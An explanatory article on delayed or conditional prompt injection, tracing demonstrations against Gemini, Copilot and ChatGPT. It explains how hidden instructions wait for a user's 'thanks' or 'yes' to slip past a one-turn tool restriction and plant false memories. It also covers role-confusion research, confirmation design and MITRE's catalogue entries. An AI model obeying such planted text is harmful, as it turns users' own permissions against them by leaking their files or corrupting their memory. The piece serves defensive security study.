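# Delayed and conditional prompt injection: hidden instructions that wait for the user's next reply

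## How an assistant comes to treat a stranger's text as the user's request

Delayed (or conditional) prompt injection is an attack on AI assistants that can read a person's mail, calendar or files and act for that person. An attacker puts an instruction in something the assistant will read, such as an email, to carry out an action once the user says something ordinary like "thanks" or "yes". The assistant reads the email and does what the user asked. When the user then says thanks, the assistant treats the reply as a request for the attacker's action, which the user knows nothing about. The security researcher Johann Rehberger reported the technique to Google in November 2023 and made it public the next year in *Google Gemini*, a post on Rehberger's blog, Embrace The Red.

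The attack relies on how developers build assistants and needs no stolen password or malicious software. Following a single request is the easiest way to see how it works.

### One request, from message to reply

An assistant consists of a language model, which produces text by predicting what comes next, and ordinary software around it. When a user types "summarise my new mail", the software sends the model that message, the developer's standing instructions and a list of tools, such as one that searches the mailbox and one that sends an email.

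The model cannot open the mailbox itself. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of the developer documentation for its Claude models, explains that the model only outputs a structured request, known as a tool call, which contains the name of a tool and the details to fill in. Other software runs the tool. Here, it searches the mailbox and then sends the model a new request containing the original messages, the model's own output and the search results. The model may then call another tool, for example to open one long message in full. This repeats until the model outputs an answer for the user.

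A turn runs from the user's message to that answer, however many tool calls come between them. The model's context is all the text it reads when it produces a reply. By the end of this first turn, the context holds four words from the user and perhaps several thousand from whoever has recently written to the user.

When the user types "thanks", a second turn begins, and the software usually sends the model the whole conversation again with the new word at the end. The emails, or at least the summary of them, are therefore still in the model's input when it interprets "thanks". They can stay there for a long time. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, mentions that ChatGPT shortens conversations that grow too long to process, and that the user may not know which parts the model can still see.

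### Indirect prompt injection

In indirect prompt injection, a third party places instructions for the assistant in content it reads on the user's behalf, such as a message sent to the user. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, 2023) described this attack when people assumed that the person prompting a model was always its user. Greshake demonstrated such attacks on Bing's chat, which then ran on GPT-4, and listed data theft and self-spreading messages among the dangers.

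In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives a more everyday example. A recruiter uses a model to score CVs against a job's requirements. A candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve them for interview, and the model does so.

Security engineers already know a similar problem, SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into, say, a web form, and the database runs them. Parameterised queries prevent this by keeping the command separate from the input, so that the database engine can never interpret the input as a command. David C argues that language models can't be protected this way because, unlike a database engine, they don't handle commands and data differently. They process all text by predicting the next token (a word or a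 piece of one). David C thinks it quite possible that prompt injection will never have a complete fix.

The developer's software wraps each part of the context in tags that give its role: system, developer, user, assistant or tool. OpenAI's *Model Spec* ranks these roles. A user's message carries authority, while tool output, quoted text and the assistant's own earlier messages carry none by default. Under this ranking, a stranger's email is only information. But the ranking is a training target, and OpenAI states in the same document that its production models do not yet fully meet it. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) likewise describes labels and delimiters in general as good engineering practice but not a hard security boundary.

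*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) provides the best evidence on why the labels have so little effect on models. Ye and colleagues wrapped passages of ordinary web text in each of five role tags and trained a simple classifier to identify the tag from the model's internal activations. Because the words were identical under every tag, the classifier could learn only what the tag itself does inside the model. They then applied it to a short conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model whose weights anyone can download. The model's reasoning passages scored 85% as "reasoning" with their original tags, 83% with all tags removed, and 85% with user tags around the entire conversation, so the tag hardly mattered compared with the style. They found much the same for text that sounds like a user but carries the tool tag, as a hostile email would.

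The measure also predicts how often attacks succeed. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attack success rate (the share of trials in which the agent carried out the attacker's intended action) rose from 2% where the classifier found the least confusion to 70% where it found the most. This is a correlation, so something else could explain it. But when Ye and colleagues rewrote only the style of a related attack that forged the model's reasoning, keeping the argument the same, its success rate fell from 61% to 10%. Deferred instructions may have an advantage over these attacks, because the message that triggers them comes from the user and doesn't need to be forged.

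### The confused deputy

A misled model can do more damage when users have given it permission to do more than write text. Computer security has had a name for this problem since 1988, when Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* described a compiler, a program that translates source code into runnable code, at the timesharing company Tymshare. The company had given the compiler permission to write in its own directory so that it could keep usage statistics there, and the company's billing file was in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing records were lost.

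Hardy argued that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the company that installed it, and had no way to keep them apart. It used the company's permission to carry out the user's request.

An assistant with access to a mailbox is in the same position. The user has let it read and send mail, while a stranger can only write to the user. If the assistant forwards the user's mail because of instructions in the stranger's text, the stranger has in effect used the user's permission. Rehberger applied Hardy's term to ChatGPT's plugins before turning to Gemini.

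Hardy's remedy was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and grants the right to write to it. The compiler would write debugging output using only a token supplied by the user, and an ordinary user would have none for the billing file. This works for a compiler because separate pieces of code write the statistics and the debugging output, so a programmer can attach the right token to each. A language model receives instructions from different sources in one stream of text. David C therefore calls models "inherently confusable" deputies and advises designers to limit what the surrounding software lets a confused model do.

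### The parts of a deferred instruction

Most of the injections so far were immediate instructions, which the attacker wants the assistant to follow as soon as it reads them. A deferred instruction is meant to be followed in a later turn. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) divides such instructions into a condition word ("if", "when", "once"), a trigger and an action, often accompanied by persuasion, such as a claim that the sender is an auditor working for the user. In the paper's running example, the trigger is a thank-you and the action is to forward the victim's mail. The assistant summarises the mail in the first turn and makes no suspicious tool call. When the user says "thanks" in the second turn, it forwards the mail.

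Rehberger calls this delayed tool invocation when the result is a tool call. According to *Delay Execution of LLM Instructions*, an entry in MITRE's ATLAS catalogue of attacks on AI systems, one reason for an attacker to wait is that some assistants refuse certain tool calls during a turn that brings in untrusted content but no longer refuse them on the next turn.

The attacker writes the email in advance and cannot watch the conversation, so the trigger has to be something the user will probably do anyway. The easiest condition to meet is that the user sends any next message, which Rehberger used in the first demonstration. A polite reply such as "thanks", "bye" or "sounds good" is nearly as likely, and it tends to come when the user has stopped paying close attention.

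An attacker can also prompt the user to give the reply that triggers the instruction. In Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation*, from February 2025, hidden text in a document made Gemini end its summary by offering to tell the user more about the subject. The triggers were "yes", "sure" and "no", which cover most likely answers. The hidden text also made Gemini copy the deferred instruction into the summary. By the second turn, the instruction was in the assistant's own earlier message as well as in the stranger's document, so an application that had discarded the document would still have passed the instruction on.

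An attacker can also narrow the attack by tying the action to a topic or kind of work (such as reviewing code or summarising financial papers), to the identity of the user or organisation, or to a date. The instruction does nothing until its condition is met, which makes it harder to discover. There is less evidence that these triggers work. Szczepaniak and colleagues tested courtesy words directly and left instructions that depend on identity, workflow or date for later study, reasoning that the same mechanism should support them.

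### What it is easily confused with

Several other attacks and features involve a delay or a hidden rule. They differ in where the rule is stored and what it takes to remove it.

| | Where it sits | What sets it off | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate instruction | The context | The model reads it | Usually the end of the turn |
| Deferred instruction | The context of one conversation | A later event, usually a reply from the user | The end of the conversation, or the loss of the text from the context |
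| Backdoor in the weights | The model itself, through its training | A cue in any conversation | A new model, or retraining that works |
| False memory entry | A store that the assistant consults in later conversations | Nothing further; the assistant reads it as a fact | Someone deletes it |
| Scheduled task | The product's scheduler | The clock | Someone cancels it |

A deferred instruction is closest in form to a backdoor, which is also a rule that lies dormant until a cue triggers it. Szczepaniak and colleagues describe the deferred instruction as a backdoor for an attacker who cannot access training and can plant only one document.

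Memory entries and scheduled tasks cause more confusion because a deferred instruction can create them. In Rehberger's 2025 demonstration, the user's "yes" led Gemini to save false facts about the user. The instruction had then been carried out, but the false facts remained for later conversations. *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026), a report by the security company SafeBreach, describes a case in which a "yes" that the user meant as an answer to a harmless question set up a task that read the user's recent messages every day at 8 pm. A deferred instruction triggered by a date differs from a scheduled task because it has no clock. It can take effect only if someone uses the assistant on that date, in a conversation that still contains the text.

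### What a "yes" approves

An honest email can also contain a condition, a trigger word and an action. For example, a travel agent might write to the user, "if you agree, reply yes and I will book it". If the assistant summarises this email, asks whether the user would like to hear the rest of the mail, and gets a "yes", it should book nothing and write to nobody. If it instead asks whether to write back to the agent and accept, and gets a "yes", it should send the acceptance.

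The email is identical in both cases, so its grammar cannot be what makes it an attack. The travel agent offers to do something once the user replies, and asks nothing of the assistant. With a deferred instruction, a third party has decided in advance what the user's reply will make the assistant do, without the user knowing.

The form of a confirmation matters because, when an assistant asks for approval in conversation, the user's answer is just more text in the context. The model has to work out what "yes" refers to from the text before it, and a stranger may have written some of that text. Asking is still sensible, and the *Model Spec* has good examples. In one, the assistant lists the bookings it is about to make and asks whether it should go ahead. In another, it proposes a cautious way to clear out a mailbox and asks whether that sounds good. OpenAI also recommends asking when it is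 unclear where an instruction came from. For example, if a user pastes in an article whose postscript says to search the user's email and forward any social security numbers, the assistant should ask whether the user really wants that.

The alternative is a separate dialog, in which software outside the model holds up the tool call, shows the user the action (for instance, "send this message to this address"), and waits for a click. The click approves that action, whatever else the context contains.

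SafeBreach's work on Gemini shows that the first kind of approval can differ greatly from what the user meant. Through trial and error, its researcher concluded that Google's newer check compared the user's last message with the assistant's last output to see whether a "yes" made sense as permission. If so, the check examined the right messages, but the attack passed it by having the assistant ask the real question in a form the user did not understand or did not hear, alongside a harmless question that the user did notice and understand.

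Rehberger advises requiring the user's confirmation for every sensitive tool call once untrusted content has entered the conversation. The confirmation dialog has to name the action, because a box that reads "Continue?" doesn't tell the user what they are approving. Dialogs also have to be fairly rare. OpenAI warns that people may get used to approving everything if an assistant asks them to confirm trivial actions too often.

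## 2023 to 2024: the first demonstration against Gemini, and why a one-turn rule fails

After Google's assistant had read text that a stranger might have written, it seemed to lose access to the user's private mail and files until the user's next message. This was the first defence that Rehberger found in the assistant, and it did not require the user to approve anything. In November 2023 Rehberger got past it with hidden instructions that told the assistant to wait for that message before acting.

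### Extensions and a first leak

Google then called Gemini "Bard" and called its tools "extensions". By September 2023, Bard could use them to search YouTube and look up flights and hotels, and the Workspace extension let it read the user's Gmail, Drive and Docs. This gave strangers a way to get text to Bard, because anyone can email a user or share a Google Doc with them without asking first.

With help from Joseph Thacker and Kai Greshake, Rehberger wrote a document that made Bard include an image in its answer, with the opening words of the user's conversation in the image's web address. Embrace The Red's *Hacking Google Bard* explains that Bard displayed images automatically, so the user's browser requested the address and sent those words to whoever ran the server. Google allowed images only from listed domains, including its own, but one of Google's domains hosts scripts that outsiders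 can write, and Rehberger used one to collect the data.

Rehberger reported the leak on 19 September 2023, and Google confirmed the fix on 19 October. The list of permitted domains had not changed and images still appeared, so Rehberger thought Google was now filtering what could go into an image's address. Willison (2023), a software developer who follows prompt injection closely, called this the first reported attack on Bard's access to personal documents. The injected instruction took effect immediately, so Bard read the document and leaked the conversation in the same turn.

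### Which extensions ran

In November Rehberger tested whether injected text could also make Bard call its extensions. This worked for Flights, Hotels and YouTube, for example when Bard was analysing an image. In one test Bard called four extensions in a single answer, but not Workspace.

The extensions that ran retrieve public information, while the Workspace extension opens the user's mail and files. Rehberger concluded on Embrace The Red that Google had foreseen the threat and had stopped the assistant from calling certain tools in a turn that brings in untrusted data. He found the approach interesting and said no other vendor had yet adopted it.

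Rehberger could see only which extensions ran, so this was an inference. Bard's training might have kept it from using the Workspace extension, or a filter might have blocked the injected text because of its wording. The next test makes a rule about turns the likelier explanation, since the same extension ran on an injected instruction one turn later. But the post doesn't say how many attempts were made, so it doesn't show how reliably the extension stayed off in the first turn or ran in the second.

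### The demonstration

Rehberger sent a long email with two instructions in its body, one inside the other. The outer instruction, meant to be followed immediately, said that everything before it was an introduction and that the email's real content was a single sentence, which the assistant should print. That sentence was the deferred instruction, which told the assistant to wait for the user's next request, then find a document about cats in the user's Drive and print it word for word.

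The user asked the assistant to retrieve the email. Rehberger's post calls the assistant Gemini, the name Google had given Bard by the time the post appeared in 2024. Gemini retrieved the email and read the attacker's text in it. The outer instruction only required Gemini to print a sentence, which needs no tool. A rule about tool calls therefore had nothing to block, and the deferred instruction entered the conversation.

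The user then asked something else, which met the condition, as any request would have. Gemini called the Workspace extension, found the document and put its text into the chat. The user had not asked for that document in either this message or the earlier request for the email.

### Why little harm followed, and what Google answered

The attacker still could not see the document, because its text had only moved from the user's Drive to the user's own chat window. Sending it to the attacker would have required a second vulnerability. The image route would have worked, but Google had closed it a month earlier. Rehberger therefore described the impact as limited for the time being.

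Rehberger judged that it would become high if someone found another way to leak data or if Google released an extension that could write or post content. Either could happen without any change to the technique. Rehberger reported the behaviour to Google that November to raise awareness, and Google confirmed that it was tracking the issue. When the post appeared in 2024, Rehberger still did not know how Google planned to deal with it.

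Meanwhile, in July 2024, Google opened the Gmail, Drive and Docs extensions to its Workspace customers as a beta, describing the apps as data sources for Gemini's answers (Google, 2024). In October, it added Calendar, Keep and Tasks, and now described extensions as a way for Gemini to interact with other apps (Google, 2024). An extension that lets Gemini interact with a calendar is close to the kind Rehberger had warned about.

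### The rule, written out

The rule that Rehberger inferred is simple enough to state exactly. Let u(t) be 1 if the assistant has read untrusted content so far in turn t, and 0 if it has not. For a sensitive tool call c in turn t, the rule is:

allow(c, t) if and only if u(t) = 0

The words "so far" matter because the user's own request needs the Workspace extension. Gemini has to fetch the email before it can read it, so the rule must allow that first call and refuse later ones. Every new user message resets u to 0 but does not clear the context. C(t), the text that the model reads in turn t, contains C(t − 1) plus whatever is new, until the application trims it.

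The table applies the rule to the demonstration. Its middle row shows what would have happened to an attacker who didn't wait.

| Moment | What is in the context | Untrusted content read this turn? | Sensitive call | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn 1, before the email arrives | The user's request | No, u(1) = 0 | Fetch the email | Allow |
| Turn 1, after the email arrives | The request and the email, with the planted text | Yes, u(1) = 1 | Search Drive for the document | Refuse |
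| Turn 2, after the user's next message | All of turn 1, including the planted text, and the new message | No, u(2) = 0 | Search Drive for the document | Allow |

The planted text is in the context both when the rule blocks the search and when it allows it. The only difference is that the user has typed something in between, which clears the flag.

The rule would be safe only if a stranger's text could influence nothing beyond the turn in which it arrived. That is true of a program that keeps nothing from one request to the next, but not of a language model that receives the whole conversation again with every message. An attack that waited longer would work just as well, because the rule treats turn 3 and turn 10 the same as long as the planted text is still in the context and the assistant has read nothing new from outside.

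The rule also treats a new message from the user as a fresh start. Rehberger compares unwanted tool calls to request forgery, an attack in which a hostile web page makes a visitor's browser send a request to another site where the visitor is logged in. Refusing sensitive calls right after the assistant has read outside text is a reasonable way to stop a forged request, because the text may well have caused the call. But in turn 2 the user has just sent a message and no outside text has come in since, so the call looks like the user's own.

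Google may also have treated anything the Workspace extension returns as untrusted. If so, finding the document would have set the flag again, but the demonstration needed only one call.

The rule did stop the attacker from reaching private files at once, and it protected a user who read the summary and closed the window. It also inconvenienced honest users very little, since someone who had just summarised an email could ask for a related document in the next message and get it. Keeping the flag set for the rest of the conversation would have stopped Rehberger's search, but it would also have hindered those users.

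### When the assistant repeats the instruction

By the second turn of the demonstration, the planted sentence was in the context twice, once in the email and once in Gemini's own answer. This is also a problem for a more careful rule.

Suppose Google had changed the rule to check the whole context for untrusted content, defined as anything labeled as tool output. Suppose also that the application discarded the email after the first turn to save space. The new rule would then find only messages from the user and Gemini, and it would allow the search, even though the attacker's sentence remained in a message labeled as the assistant's. To detect the sentence, the software would have to record that Gemini wrote that message after reading a stranger's email.

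The model can be misled in the same way. When the assistant has already said what it will do next, the conversation looks as though the user has seen and accepted that plan. Labeling that text as the assistant's is unlikely to prevent this, since such labels had little effect in the experiments by Ye and colleagues.

In *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, a 2026 Embrace The Red write-up of a conference talk about Microsoft's Copilot assistants, Rehberger explains that attackers often have the model repeat the planted instructions because this makes them more likely to work. In one example, text in an uploaded file made the Copilot in Microsoft's Edge browser write the deferred instruction as the second sentence of its summary and end by asking whether the information had been helpful. If the user answered "yes", Copilot opened a web address that contained the facts it had stored about the user.

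This is the experience of someone who has built many such attacks, and the post does not compare success rates with and without the repetition. Repetition also makes the attack easier to notice, because it puts the instruction on the user's screen. In the Gemini demonstration, anyone who read the answer closely could have seen what would happen next, and Rehberger acknowledged that the victim might notice.

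The talk gives a second reason to delay an instruction, which is that the attack can become more reliable. According to Embrace The Red, the delay sometimes gets past a security control, which is software that blocks a call outright, but more often it gets past a guardrail, which only makes the model less likely to obey. In 2025, Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version for businesses, would save false memories on an immediate instruction, but Rehberger still used a delayed one for reliability. Fixing the one-turn rule therefore removes only the original reason to delay. Microsoft reported the memory attacks fixed in December 2025, and fixed the main route for leaking data in March 2026.

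### What was new about it

Rehberger called planted triggers "not new, and a rather obvious attack technique". The open question was whether, after an assistant had refused to open private data, a planted instruction could later make it do so without the user knowingly authorising it.

Rehberger was working on conditional instructions for Microsoft 365 Copilot in the same months. Embrace The Red's *Who Am I?* describes the result, and Willison (2024) linked to it on 3 March 2024. The title refers to a command that intruders often run first on a compromised computer to learn whose account they have. Copilot made that step easy because Microsoft gave the model access to the user's name, job title and manager.

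Rehberger sent one email to three people, Rehberger included. Most of it was a biography of Albert Einstein, and the rest gave a different instruction for each recipient's name. The three then joined a video call and had Copilot analyse the email in Edge and Teams. Copilot introduced itself to Rehberger under a pirate's name. It told the second recipient that the message was not for them and that access was denied. It gave the third a rather long explanation of the task, followed by a summary that replaced Einstein's university in Zurich with the University of Washington.

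Each person got the result meant for them. The explanation might have made the third recipient suspicious, but Rehberger noted that an attacker could have Copilot leave it out. The test used one email and three recipients, so it shows that the attack is possible but not how often it works. Rehberger pointed out that conditions could also depend on the user's job title, or on whether the user asked for a summary or a translation. An attacker could send the same email to a whole company, with instructions that take effect only when the chief executive opens it.

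These conditions differ from the one in the Gemini email because Copilot could check the reader's name as soon as it read the message, so the instruction took effect in that same turn. A one-turn rule would have blocked any sensitive tool call triggered by such an email, but not the altered biography, because changing a summary requires no tool. Microsoft told Rehberger that the finding did not need immediate servicing, and he agreed that the company could do little about it.

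Attackers did not have to wait for the user's next reply in Copilot. Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Copilot* describes an attack that Rehberger disclosed to Microsoft in stages in January and February 2024. A malicious email made Copilot immediately search the user's other messages, without human approval, and hide what it found in a link as invisible characters. Clicking the link sent the data out. Rehberger's survey of such exploits, *Trust No AI* (2024), dates Microsoft's fix to July 2024. Google's rule would have blocked the attack's initial search, so despite its faults it was better than Microsoft's protection at the time.

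By then, attacks on OpenAI's plugins for ChatGPT had led to a different remedy, which was to ask the user before acting. One of Rehberger's attacks used a web page to steal a user's email through the plugin for Zapier, a service that connects applications. The fix was to ask the user before sending an email. In another attack, a web page made a plugin called Chat with Code turn private code repositories public, and OpenAI removed the plugin. For the custom actions that replaced plugins, OpenAI let developers mark an action as consequential, which makes ChatGPT ask the user first.

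The action triggers this kind of confirmation whichever turn the call comes in, so an attacker can't avoid it by waiting. Unlike Google's rule, though, it also interrupts honest users.

The survey also shows that the Gemini finding seemed minor at the end of 2024. Rehberger gave conditional injection its own heading, among attacks that corrupt information, and used the Copilot email as the example. He did not include the demonstration against Gemini's Workspace extension, perhaps because no data had left the user's account.

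### How MITRE catalogued it

Security teams use MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020) catalogue to name attacks consistently and to check which ones their defences cover. According to its data file, MITRE created the entry for the technique, Delay Execution of LLM Instructions (AML.T0094), on 4 November 2025 and last modified it on 27 May 2026. MITRE created a separate entry for the Gemini demonstration (AML.CS0038) on 7 November 2025 and last modified it on 26 November. Both entries came about two years after Rehberger's report to Google.

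MITRE dates the demonstration to February 2024, although Rehberger did the testing in November 2023. It also dates the Bard image leak to 23 November 2023, more than a month after Google had confirmed the fix. The dates in the file are reliable for when MITRE recorded an attack, but not for when somebody first carried it out.

The case entry divides the demonstration into six steps:

| Step | MITRE's category |
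|---|---|
| Rehberger writes the prompt | Resource development |
| The prompt reaches the victim in a long email | Initial access |
| The user asks Gemini about the email, and Gemini follows the prompt | Execution |
| The instruction waits for the next interaction | Defense evasion |
| Gemini calls the Workspace extension | Privilege escalation |
| The document's text enters the chat | Collection |

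Waiting counts as evasion because it was meant to get around a control. The Workspace call counts as privilege escalation because it let the attacker's instructions run with the user's permissions. The list ends at collection and has no step for exfiltration, MITRE's term for getting data out, which fits Rehberger's account of the limited impact.

MITRE classes the case as an exercise rather than an incident and grades the technique "Demonstrated". It reserves the higher grade, "Realized", for techniques that real attackers have used. The case entry also presents the one-turn restriction as an established fact about Gemini, but it cites only Rehberger's post, so it does not independently confirm the inference.

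MITRE's catalogue contains a better rule than the one Rehberger got past. On 29 October 2025, six days before it added the technique, MITRE added advice to restrict tool calls once untrusted data enters the model's context. It says developers should consider blocking automatic calls from then on or asking the user to confirm them, and always asking before actions with serious consequences. Because the advice refers to context, not turns, it would cover the search Gemini ran in the second turn.

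MITRE links the advice to unwanted tool calls and leaks through tools, but not to delayed instructions. D3FEND, MITRE's catalogue of countermeasures, repeats the technique's definition but does not yet link anything to it. In July 2026, MITRE added guidance for red teams, the testers who attack a system on its owner's behalf. It recommends planting harmless instructions that a later user action will trigger, then checking whether the system restricts what follows.

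## Late 2024 to February 2025: false memories saved after a "yes"

On 19 November 2024, Google gave paying Gemini subscribers a feature that stores facts and preferences for later conversations. Rehberger had already warned that delayed tool invocation would become more serious once Gemini could write as well as read. In December he reported to Google that a document could make Gemini save false facts about a user who had only said "yes" to a harmless question.

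### What Gemini saves

Google called the feature Saved Info and at first offered it only in English, as Android Central's *Google's 'Saved Info' for Gemini can remember what you want, just ask* (2024) reported. A user can type an entry on a settings page or ask Gemini to remember something. When asked, Gemini saves the entry through a tool call, which an injected instruction can target like any other. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* gives examples of facts, such as that the user has no car, and standing instructions, such as always to suggest vegetarian recipes. According to Android Authority, Gemini uses the entries in every new chat by default.

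The attacker wants a false memory to stay in the account and influence what Gemini tells the user, so there is no need to get data out, as there was with the private document in the 2023 attack. The false memory also outlasts the document that caused it. After one successful attack, Gemini brings the memory into conversations that have nothing to do with that document.

### The demonstration

Rehberger paid for a month's subscription, uploaded a document about Albert Einstein, and asked Gemini to summarise it. Hidden text at the top of the document made Gemini end its summary with the deferred instruction and an offer to tell the user more about Einstein. The user saw an ordinary summary, one odd sentence about saving a memory, and a friendly question.

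Rehberger answered "yes". Embrace The Red shows that Gemini then called its memory tool and saved that the user was nicknamed Wunderwuzzi, was 102 years old, liked ice cream and cookies, and thought the earth was flat. The entries appeared on the settings page. To check whether Gemini also used them, Rehberger asked it how old he was, and it repeated the false age.

The one-turn rule seemed to cover the memory tool too, so an instruction to save the facts during the summary should have failed. Rehberger again inferred the rule from Gemini's behaviour, and he didn't say how many attempts he made in either case. The planted text also listed "no" as a trigger, but he demonstrated the attack only with "yes".

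### What the closing question adds

Whatever the user asked next would trigger the instructions in the 2023 email. "Yes", "sure" and "no" are a much narrower set of triggers, but the question gives the user a reason to reply. Without it, someone who has received the summary they asked for may close the window and never trigger the instructions.

It also makes the reply predictable, and because "no" is on the list, declining the offer has the same effect as accepting it. The user can avoid this only by ignoring the question and typing something else, or by leaving.

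A bare "yes" also helps the attack work on the model, because its meaning comes from the previous message, whose ending the attacker dictated. According to Rehberger, Gemini treats the reply as a direct instruction from the user to save the facts. This explanation fits "no" less well, which is hard to read as consent. With "no", the attack depends on Gemini applying the planted rule literally, so the missing example matters.

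Rehberger called the technique "a bit of a social engineering/phishing attack" because it has to deceive the user as well as the model. The user may notice the planted condition, but Rehberger expected this to become less likely as models handled longer texts and gave longer answers.

### ChatGPT's memory needed no delay

OpenAI added a memory feature to ChatGPT in February 2024, and Learn Prompting's *Hacking ChatGPT's Memory System using Prompt Injection* dates Rehberger's first attacks on it to May. In Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT*, he described three ways he tried to get untrusted text into a conversation. The table compares them with the Gemini attack.

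| Where the planted text was | Did an immediate instruction save a memory? | What else worked |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, a linked Google Doc | Yes | Nothing else needed |
| ChatGPT, an uploaded image | Yes | Nothing else needed |
| ChatGPT, a web page | Not on its own | Asking for a picture and a memory together; a delayed instruction, unreliably |
| Gemini, an uploaded document | Apparently not | A delayed instruction |

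Every bullet point in the Google Doc became a memory, so Rehberger could create dozens of false entries at once. An injected instruction could also delete everything ChatGPT had stored.

The web page was the exception, because ChatGPT read it but would not call the memory tool. Rehberger first suspected a firm rule against tool calls after browsing. Then he put a combined request for a picture and a memory on the page, and ChatGPT saved the memory at least two or three times. A firm rule would have blocked that call, so he concluded that OpenAI had only made the model less likely to make such calls. A delayed instruction also worked a few times, but he called it flaky.

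Delay was most useful against Gemini, whose defence appeared to lapse when the user sent another message. Attackers had no reason to wait if they could write to memory immediately, and if a model tended to refuse but had no firm defence, waiting was one of several tricks available. Techzine's *A new hack corrupts Gemini's long-term memory* reported that Google and other developers restricted memory writes after Rehberger's attacks on ChatGPT, which may be why Gemini had a defence within weeks of the memory feature's launch.

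Immediate instructions still worked elsewhere. For *Hidden in Memory* (2026), Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues used one language model to write planted texts and another to criticise the failures, until they had a template that worked across many documents. On the live websites, the template planted the intended memory in 24 of 25 cases each on ChatGPT and Claude, and in 22 of 25 on Kimi, a Chinese assistant. They had picked these cases from attacks that had already succeeded in the laboratory, so the figures overstate how often such attacks succeed in general.

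Pulipaka and colleagues did not try the live Gemini app. Gemini 3.1 Pro is much newer than the model Rehberger attacked, but when they tested it in the laboratory with a memory tool, it still saved 88.6% of the false preferences and beliefs, and 67% of the entries meant to steer its later actions. They also found that results depended heavily on the software around the model. GPT-5.5 saved nearly everything in a setup like ChatGPT's, and less when they gave it the document format and memory tool of a rival product. Any protection in Google's app may therefore come mostly from the software around the model.

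### Low likelihood, low impact

Rehberger reported the memory attack more than a year after he had reported the underlying technique, and he published it in February 2025. Users can delete what Gemini has saved, so OECD's *Hackers Exploit Prompt Injection to Corrupt Google Gemini's Memory* (2025), an entry dated 11 February in an AI incident monitor, overstated the damage by describing it as permanent. OpenAI had closed the equivalent report about ChatGPT as a model safety issue, not a security vulnerability. Google classed the Gemini attack as an abuse-related risk with low likelihood and low impact, but left its product team free to fix it.

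There are good reasons for the "low likelihood" assessment. The victim had to be a paying Gemini user, obtain the attacker's file, ask for a summary, overlook the odd sentence and then reply. Gemini also displays a notice with a link to the saved entries when it saves a memory, so an attentive user could delete the false one within a minute. But the notice appears only after the memory has been saved. And apart from overlooking the sentence, the victim is using Gemini as intended, by asking it to summarise a file someone else wrote and answering a question about it.

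Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, reached a higher rating with a method adapted from a security standard for cars. They average six scores, each from 0 to 3, for the equipment, expertise, opportunity, inside knowledge, preparation time and user interaction that an attack needs, with 3 the easiest for the attacker. An attack on Gemini through an email, invitation or shared file gets

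(3 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2) / 6 = 2.5,

which counts as "very likely" because it is above 2.4. They judged the impact of false memories to be minor, and their matrix turns that combination into a medium risk. Rehberger's attack asks more of the user than a glance at the calendar, but even a score of 0 for user interaction leaves an average of 2.17. That is "likely", and the risk is still medium.

These scores measure how easy an attack is to mount, not how often it would work. Nassi and colleagues rated the memory attack based on Rehberger's post and did not repeat the attack themselves. SafeBreach later disclosed that delayed instructions in the same project had reached Gemini's other tools but never its memory.

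Likelihood also depends on motive, and evidence of motive came a year after Google's rating. In 60 days of email traffic, Microsoft (2026) found 50 different prompts from 31 companies that tried to plant a recommendation in an assistant's memory, typically by telling it to remember the company as a trusted source. The companies were real businesses in fields such as health, finance and law, and at least one sold security products. They put the prompt in a link behind a "Summarize with AI" button, so that a click entered it as though the user had typed it, and did not use deferred instructions. Microsoft did not measure how many attempts succeeded, but the attempts show that ordinary marketers, and not only criminals, have a motive to write to the memory of people's assistants.

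"Low impact" is harder to defend. It fits the entries Rehberger chose, which were silly and easy to delete, but an attacker would choose different ones. Pulipaka and colleagues placed false entries among harmless ones and started new conversations without the original document. When the false entry was in Gemini 3.1 Pro's context and was relevant to the user's request, it affected 83% of conversations and 89% of tasks in which the model could use tools. For unrelated requests, it affected 5% and 17%. A false age will therefore seldom matter, but a false preference about where to send files could matter every time the user shares one.

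Rehberger had already shown a worse case with ChatGPT. In Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*, the saved entry was an instruction that made the Mac app send the attacker everything the user typed and every answer, including in later conversations. OpenAI closed the route used to send the data out, but according to Techzine this did not address the planting of false memories. Google had also closed the known route for sending data out of Gemini, which supports Google's rating as of December 2024. That rating holds only until someone finds another route, and an entry planted in the meantime would still be there.

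### What Google changed afterwards

Rehberger promised to amend his post if Google fixed the vulnerability, and the post has no amendment. The failed attempts that SafeBreach disclosed suggest a stricter check on memory writes, but they don't show whether Google introduced it in response to his report.

The changes Google did announce expanded Gemini's memory. Google began offering Saved Info to people who do not pay for Gemini. In 2025, Google's *Gemini adds Temporary Chats and new personalization features* introduced a setting, on by default, that lets Gemini learn a user's preferences from past conversations. This could give planted text another way into later conversations, without any request to save anything. The same update added Temporary Chats, which Gemini does not use for personalisation and Google keeps for up to 72 hours. A cautious user could open a stranger's document in a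 Temporary Chat.

Google still tells users on its help page that they can save information just by asking during a conversation, and the page describes no confirmation step like the one Rehberger had recommended. According to the page, a "Your saved info" label usually appears under answers that drew on saved entries, but Gemini sometimes shows it by mistake.

### Entries that contain a condition

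Rehberger's false memories of 2024 were statements about the user, but a memory entry can also be a rule. The vegetarian example on Google's help page does nothing until the user asks for a recipe. Pulipaka and colleagues give a malicious example, an entry claiming that the user always wants exported files uploaded to a certain address. It would have no effect until the user exported a file, perhaps months later.

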